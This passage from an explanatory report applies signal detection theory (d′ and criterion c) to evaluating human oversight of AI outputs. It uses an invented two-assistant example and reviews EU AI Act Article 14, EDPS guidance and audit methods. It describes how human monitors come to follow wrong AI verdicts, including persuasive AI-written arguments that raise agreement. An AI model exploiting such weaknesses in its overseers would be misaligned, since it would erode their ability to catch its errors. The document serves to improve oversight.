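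4. Report d′ and c with intervals, and the change in each from the baseline. If raters gave graded answers, add the ROC curve. Without an interval, nobody can tell a finding of no change from a study too small to detect one.
5. State how common flawed outputs and correct advice were in the test, how common you expect them to be in use, and what you told raters about this. Tests usually contain extra errors, which affects both accuracy and the raters' criterion.
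6. Show the expected cost over a range of cost ratios. Readers who disagree about how bad a missed flaw is can each find their own column, and see whether the disagreement affects the choice.
7. Give the results at both levels. Item-level results describe the quality of the final ratings, while advice-level results describe how well raters protect against the assistant's mistakes.

### A completed example

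Suppose an organisation tests two assistants for people who check AI outputs. All figures are invented. Both assistants show the same AI's verdict on each output, either "flawed" or "sound". Assistant A adds quotations from sources, and assistant B adds a fluent argument for the verdict. Three separate groups of 50 people rate the same 1,000 outputs, and each person rates 20 of them. One group uses A, one uses B and one works unaided.

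The signal is a flawed output at the item level and a correct AI verdict at the advice level. At the advice level, "yes" means that the rater ends up agreeing with the AI. Of the 1,000 outputs in the test, 300 are flawed, and the AI's verdict is right on 800. In use, the organisation expects only 10% of outputs to be flawed, and the AI should be right about 86% of the time. Nobody told the raters any of these figures.

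| | Unaided | With A | With B | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outputs rejected in the test** | | | | |
| Flawed, AI flagged it (right) | 130 of 180 | 143 of 180 | 155 of 180 | 180 of 180 |
| Flawed, AI cleared it (wrong) | 72 of 120 | 82 of 120 | 48 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Sound, AI cleared it (right) | 174 of 620 | 129 of 620 | 85 of 620 | 0 of 620 |
| Sound, AI flagged it (wrong) | 32 of 80 | 26 of 80 | 48 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
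| Accuracy | 69.6% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| **Item level** | | | | |
| Hit rate, false-alarm rate | 67%, 29% | 75%, 22% | 68%, 19% | 60%, 11% |
| d′ (95% interval) | 0.99 (0.81 to 1.17) | 1.44 (1.26 to 1.63) | 1.34 (1.15 to 1.52) | 1.46 (1.27 to 1.65) |
| c (95% interval) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | 0.21 (0.12 to 0.30) | 0.48 (0.38 to 0.57) |
| **Advice level** | | | | |
| Hit rate, false-alarm rate | 72%, 40% | 79%, 32% | 86%, 60% | |
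| d′ (95% interval) | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.03) | 1.28 (1.08 to 1.49) | 0.84 (0.63 to 1.04) | |
| c (95% interval) | −0.16 (−0.26 to −0.07) | −0.17 (−0.28 to −0.07) | −0.67 (−0.78 to −0.57) | |
| **Expected errors per 1,000 outputs in use** | | | | |
| Flawed outputs accepted | 33 | 25 | 32 | 40 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 265 | 199 | 171 | 103 |
| **Expected cost per 1,000 outputs in use** | | | | |
| A miss is as bad as a false alarm | 298 | 224 | 203 | 143 |
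| 5 times as bad | 428 | 324 | 333 | 303 |
| 10 times as bad | 592 | 449 | 494 | 503 |
| 20 times as bad | 918 | 699 | 818 | 903 |

One unit of harm is the harm from rejecting one sound output. The intervals assume that every rating is independent. A real report should calculate them by resampling raters and items.

The two assistants differ in advice-level d′ by 0.44 (interval 0.15 to 0.74). An evaluator who compared only accuracy would call them equal, and one who compared only item-level d′ could not distinguish them, since that gap is 0.11 (−0.15 to 0.37). Of the 120 flawed outputs that the AI wrongly cleared, unaided raters caught 72, raters with A caught 82 and raters with B caught 48.

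If the AI's accuracy later fell to 50%, and raters kept following the same shares of its correct and wrong verdicts, the raters' accuracy would be about 74% with A and 63% with B, compared with 66% for unaided raters.

Neither d′ nor c shows which option has the lowest expected cost. With 10% of outputs flawed, that option is the AI alone until a miss is about 6.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and A beyond that, but never B. These figures assume that raters reject the same shares of flawed and sound outputs in use as they did in the test. When flaws are rarer than in the test, people usually become more reluctant to report them, so the raters may miss more than the table predicts.

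Each result supports a limited conclusion.

| Result | A sentence it permits | A sentence it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is 77% with either assistant | "Raters made equally many errors with A and B in this test." | "A and B are equally safe." |
| With A, advice-level d′ rose by 0.45 (0.16 to 0.73) | "A helped raters tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones." | "A will help just as much when the AI makes new kinds of mistake." |
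| With B, advice-level c fell by 0.51 (0.36 to 0.65) | "B made raters readier to agree with the AI." | "B made raters trust the AI too much." |
| With B, advice-level d′ changed by 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.29) | "Any change in discrimination was smaller than 0.3." | "B has no effect on discrimination." |
| With B, item-level d′ rose by 0.35 (0.09 to 0.60) | "The final ratings separated flawed from sound outputs better with B than without it." | "B taught raters to recognise flaws." |
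| A has the lowest expected cost when misses are 10 times as bad | "A is the best choice if misses are that bad and 10% of outputs are flawed." | "A is the best choice." |

The sentence about trusting the AI too much fails because a shift in c isn't necessarily a mistake. Whether −0.67 is too lenient depends on the best criterion. In this test, −0.67 would be the best criterion if following a wrong verdict were about 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

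### Matching the remedy to the finding

If discrimination is poor, raters need better evidence or more skill, or the organisation needs different raters. If discrimination is adequate but the criterion is in the wrong place, the organisation can change the instructions, the incentives, what raters know about base rates, or the rule that turns ratings into decisions. The evidence is stronger for some of these remedies than for others.

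Giving people better evidence is the remedy for poor discrimination with the most direct support. More informative confidence scores helped Li and Steyvers's participants, and quotations without a verdict helped Jain and colleagues' less practised raters. The quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly once raters had more practice. An organisation should therefore test new evidence on experienced raters, who will be the ones using it.

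The case for training operators is weaker than it looks. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends showing operators examples of the system's failures. It cites research in which this reduced automation bias. But people who have just watched a system fail several times have a reason to reject more of its recommendations, whether right or wrong, so the reduction may reflect only a stricter criterion. Experiments on periodic feedback did find better discrimination (a higher d′), but they used simple signals that people had to watch for.

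Choosing a rater who knows the task can also help. The EDPS argues that only someone with the relevant expertise may be able to effectively oversee a system that reads medical scans. Benk and Miller similarly found that knowledge of the task predicted d′, though their participants were solving word puzzles.

When the criterion is the problem, the obvious first step is to tell raters which error matters more. The EDPS suggests doing so, and contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment with a hospital that misses a breast cancer. This is better than a general warning to be careful because it tells raters how serious each error is relative to the other, which should determine where they set their criterion. But people tend to adjust their criteria too little, so the instruction may not be enough.

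Incentives have to penalise the worse error more heavily, which Jain and colleagues' bonus for overall accuracy did not do. Existing incentives may also encourage people to accept AI outputs too readily. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. The EDPS reports that, under such targets, many employees working on Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, processed automated debt notices without properly reviewing them. The targets may have harmed discrimination as well, because people can't tell a good notice from a bad one without examining the case.

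Information about base rates works well on AI raters, as Laubrock's experiments showed. People also respond to it, but usually too little.

Changing the decision rule doesn't require any rater to judge differently. Most of the advantage of Berger and colleagues' tree, in which an independent second person settles disagreements, came from a better-placed criterion. The EDPS recommends the related *four-eyes principle*, in which two people check the same decision, one after the other or separately. Suppose two raters with assistant B judge each output separately, and either can reject it. If their errors were independent, they would miss 31 of the 300 flawed outputs instead of 97, but would reject 241 of the 700 sound ones instead of 133. The item-level criterion would move from 0.21 to −0.43. The real improvement would probably be smaller because both raters see the same verdict and argument,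 so they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Some remedies may change both discrimination and bias. Airport screeners use *Threat Image Projection*, software that inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells the screener whether they caught each one. The EDPS presents it as a way to keep overseers attentive. More frequent threats should make people more willing to report one, and the feedback may improve discrimination. An organisation that adopts the method should measure d′ and c before and after, preferably on real errors as well as planted ones.

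The EDPS also proposes asking people for their own judgement before they see the advice. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the arrest-prediction experiment suggests that this helps more with a misplaced criterion than with poor discrimination.

### What regulators and assessors ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 specifies no metric, and it mentions over-reliance but not the opposite error of rejecting good advice.

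Laux and Ruschemeier see two dangers in this wording. Providers may treat it as a duty to display a warning, although awareness of a bias doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. Or they may encourage people to reject too many of the system's outputs, which would harm the organisation that uses the system and the people the system affects. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Article should require measures that actually make automation bias less likely. They add that a provider who designed a system to minimise the expected cost of errors would go beyond what the Article's wording requires.

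Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), until late 2027 the question "is the human fallback real?" will be settled by contract, if at all. A buyer could therefore ask for the counts in the example table as a condition of purchase.

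Technical standards may eventually fill the gap. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, was open for comment until 7 October 2026 and has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". Any test that counted only how often people follow wrong advice would give a perfect score to someone who rejected every recommendation.

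Langer and colleagues describe methods for testing compliance with Article 14, ranging from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that overseers have learned about their tendency to trust AI too much. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed errors, intervened when necessary and accurately overrode bad decisions. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one without having effective oversight. Experiments provide better evidence but need time and expertise, and the results may not apply elsewhere or after the system changes.

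As a workable middle ground, Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give clear results. They do not ask for d′ and c, but their experiment would produce the data needed to calculate them if the researchers also recorded how often overseers rejected good outputs. With one more checklist question, auditors could find out whether the organisation can supply the counts split by the AI's verdict and the correct answer.

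Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection. For monitoring to succeed, they say, the relevant cues must be available, and overseers must notice them and interpret them correctly. Missing or unnoticed cues reduce discrimination. Weighing cues badly also reduces discrimination, but interpretation affects the criterion too, which depends partly on prior beliefs and the perceived costs of errors. Gaube and colleagues provide a template in which organisations document their decision thresholds and measurable outcomes, such as lower error rates. But the framework doesn't specify a metric, and an organisation could report the same reduction in errors with assistant A or B.

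The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of how far operators depend on automated decisions. It cites VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk, whose recommendations police followed in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises doubts about whether officers were exercising their own judgement. The agreement rate alone can't show whether they were. Suppose the system were right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Officers who followed every correct recommendation and half of the wrong ones would agree with it 95% of the time and catch 50 of its 100 errors. Officers who followed a random 95% of its recommendations would have the same agreement rate but catch only about five errors.

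Another study that the EDPS describes comes closer to measuring discrimination, in the sense of telling fair recommendations from unfair ones. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, and found them no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. If fair recommendations are the signal, accepting both kinds equally often gives a d′ of about zero. Warning these professionals to follow the AI less would have made them reject more fair recommendations as well as more unfair ones.

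None of these four sources, which include Article 14 and the EDPS's paper, requires evaluators to report discrimination and the criterion separately, so evaluators can still report a single figure that is easy to misread. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. That share depends on how many other errors they made. If better training halved the other errors but left the number caused by automation bias unchanged, the share would rise to 62.5%, and the clinicians would appear to rely on the AI more.

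### Readers who have never heard of d′

The people who decide whether to deploy an assistant may not know whether a d′ of 1.28 is good, and a negative criterion is even harder to interpret. A report that few readers can follow may influence decisions less than a simple over-reliance rate, even if the report is more accurate.

An evaluation should report error counts per 1,000 items beside the estimates, because a manager can understand them without knowing statistics. In 1,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, raters with A would accept 25 flawed outputs and reject 199 sound ones, compared with 32 and 171 for raters with B. Counts of how often raters followed wrong advice are just as clear. Of the AI's 200 wrong verdicts in the test, raters with A followed 64 and raters with B followed 120. The counts need intervals too. With this much data, the difference of 7 missed flaws between A and B could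 be anything from almost zero to about 15.

d′ and c should stay in the report because the counts describe only the present arrangement. From the counts alone, a manager might suppose that a warning to be more sceptical could make B as good as A. But if d′ stayed at 0.84, raters strict enough to follow only 64 of the 200 wrong verdicts would also follow only about 516 of the 800 correct ones. With A, they followed 634. Accuracy with B would drop from 77% to 65%, which is lower than it was without any assistant.
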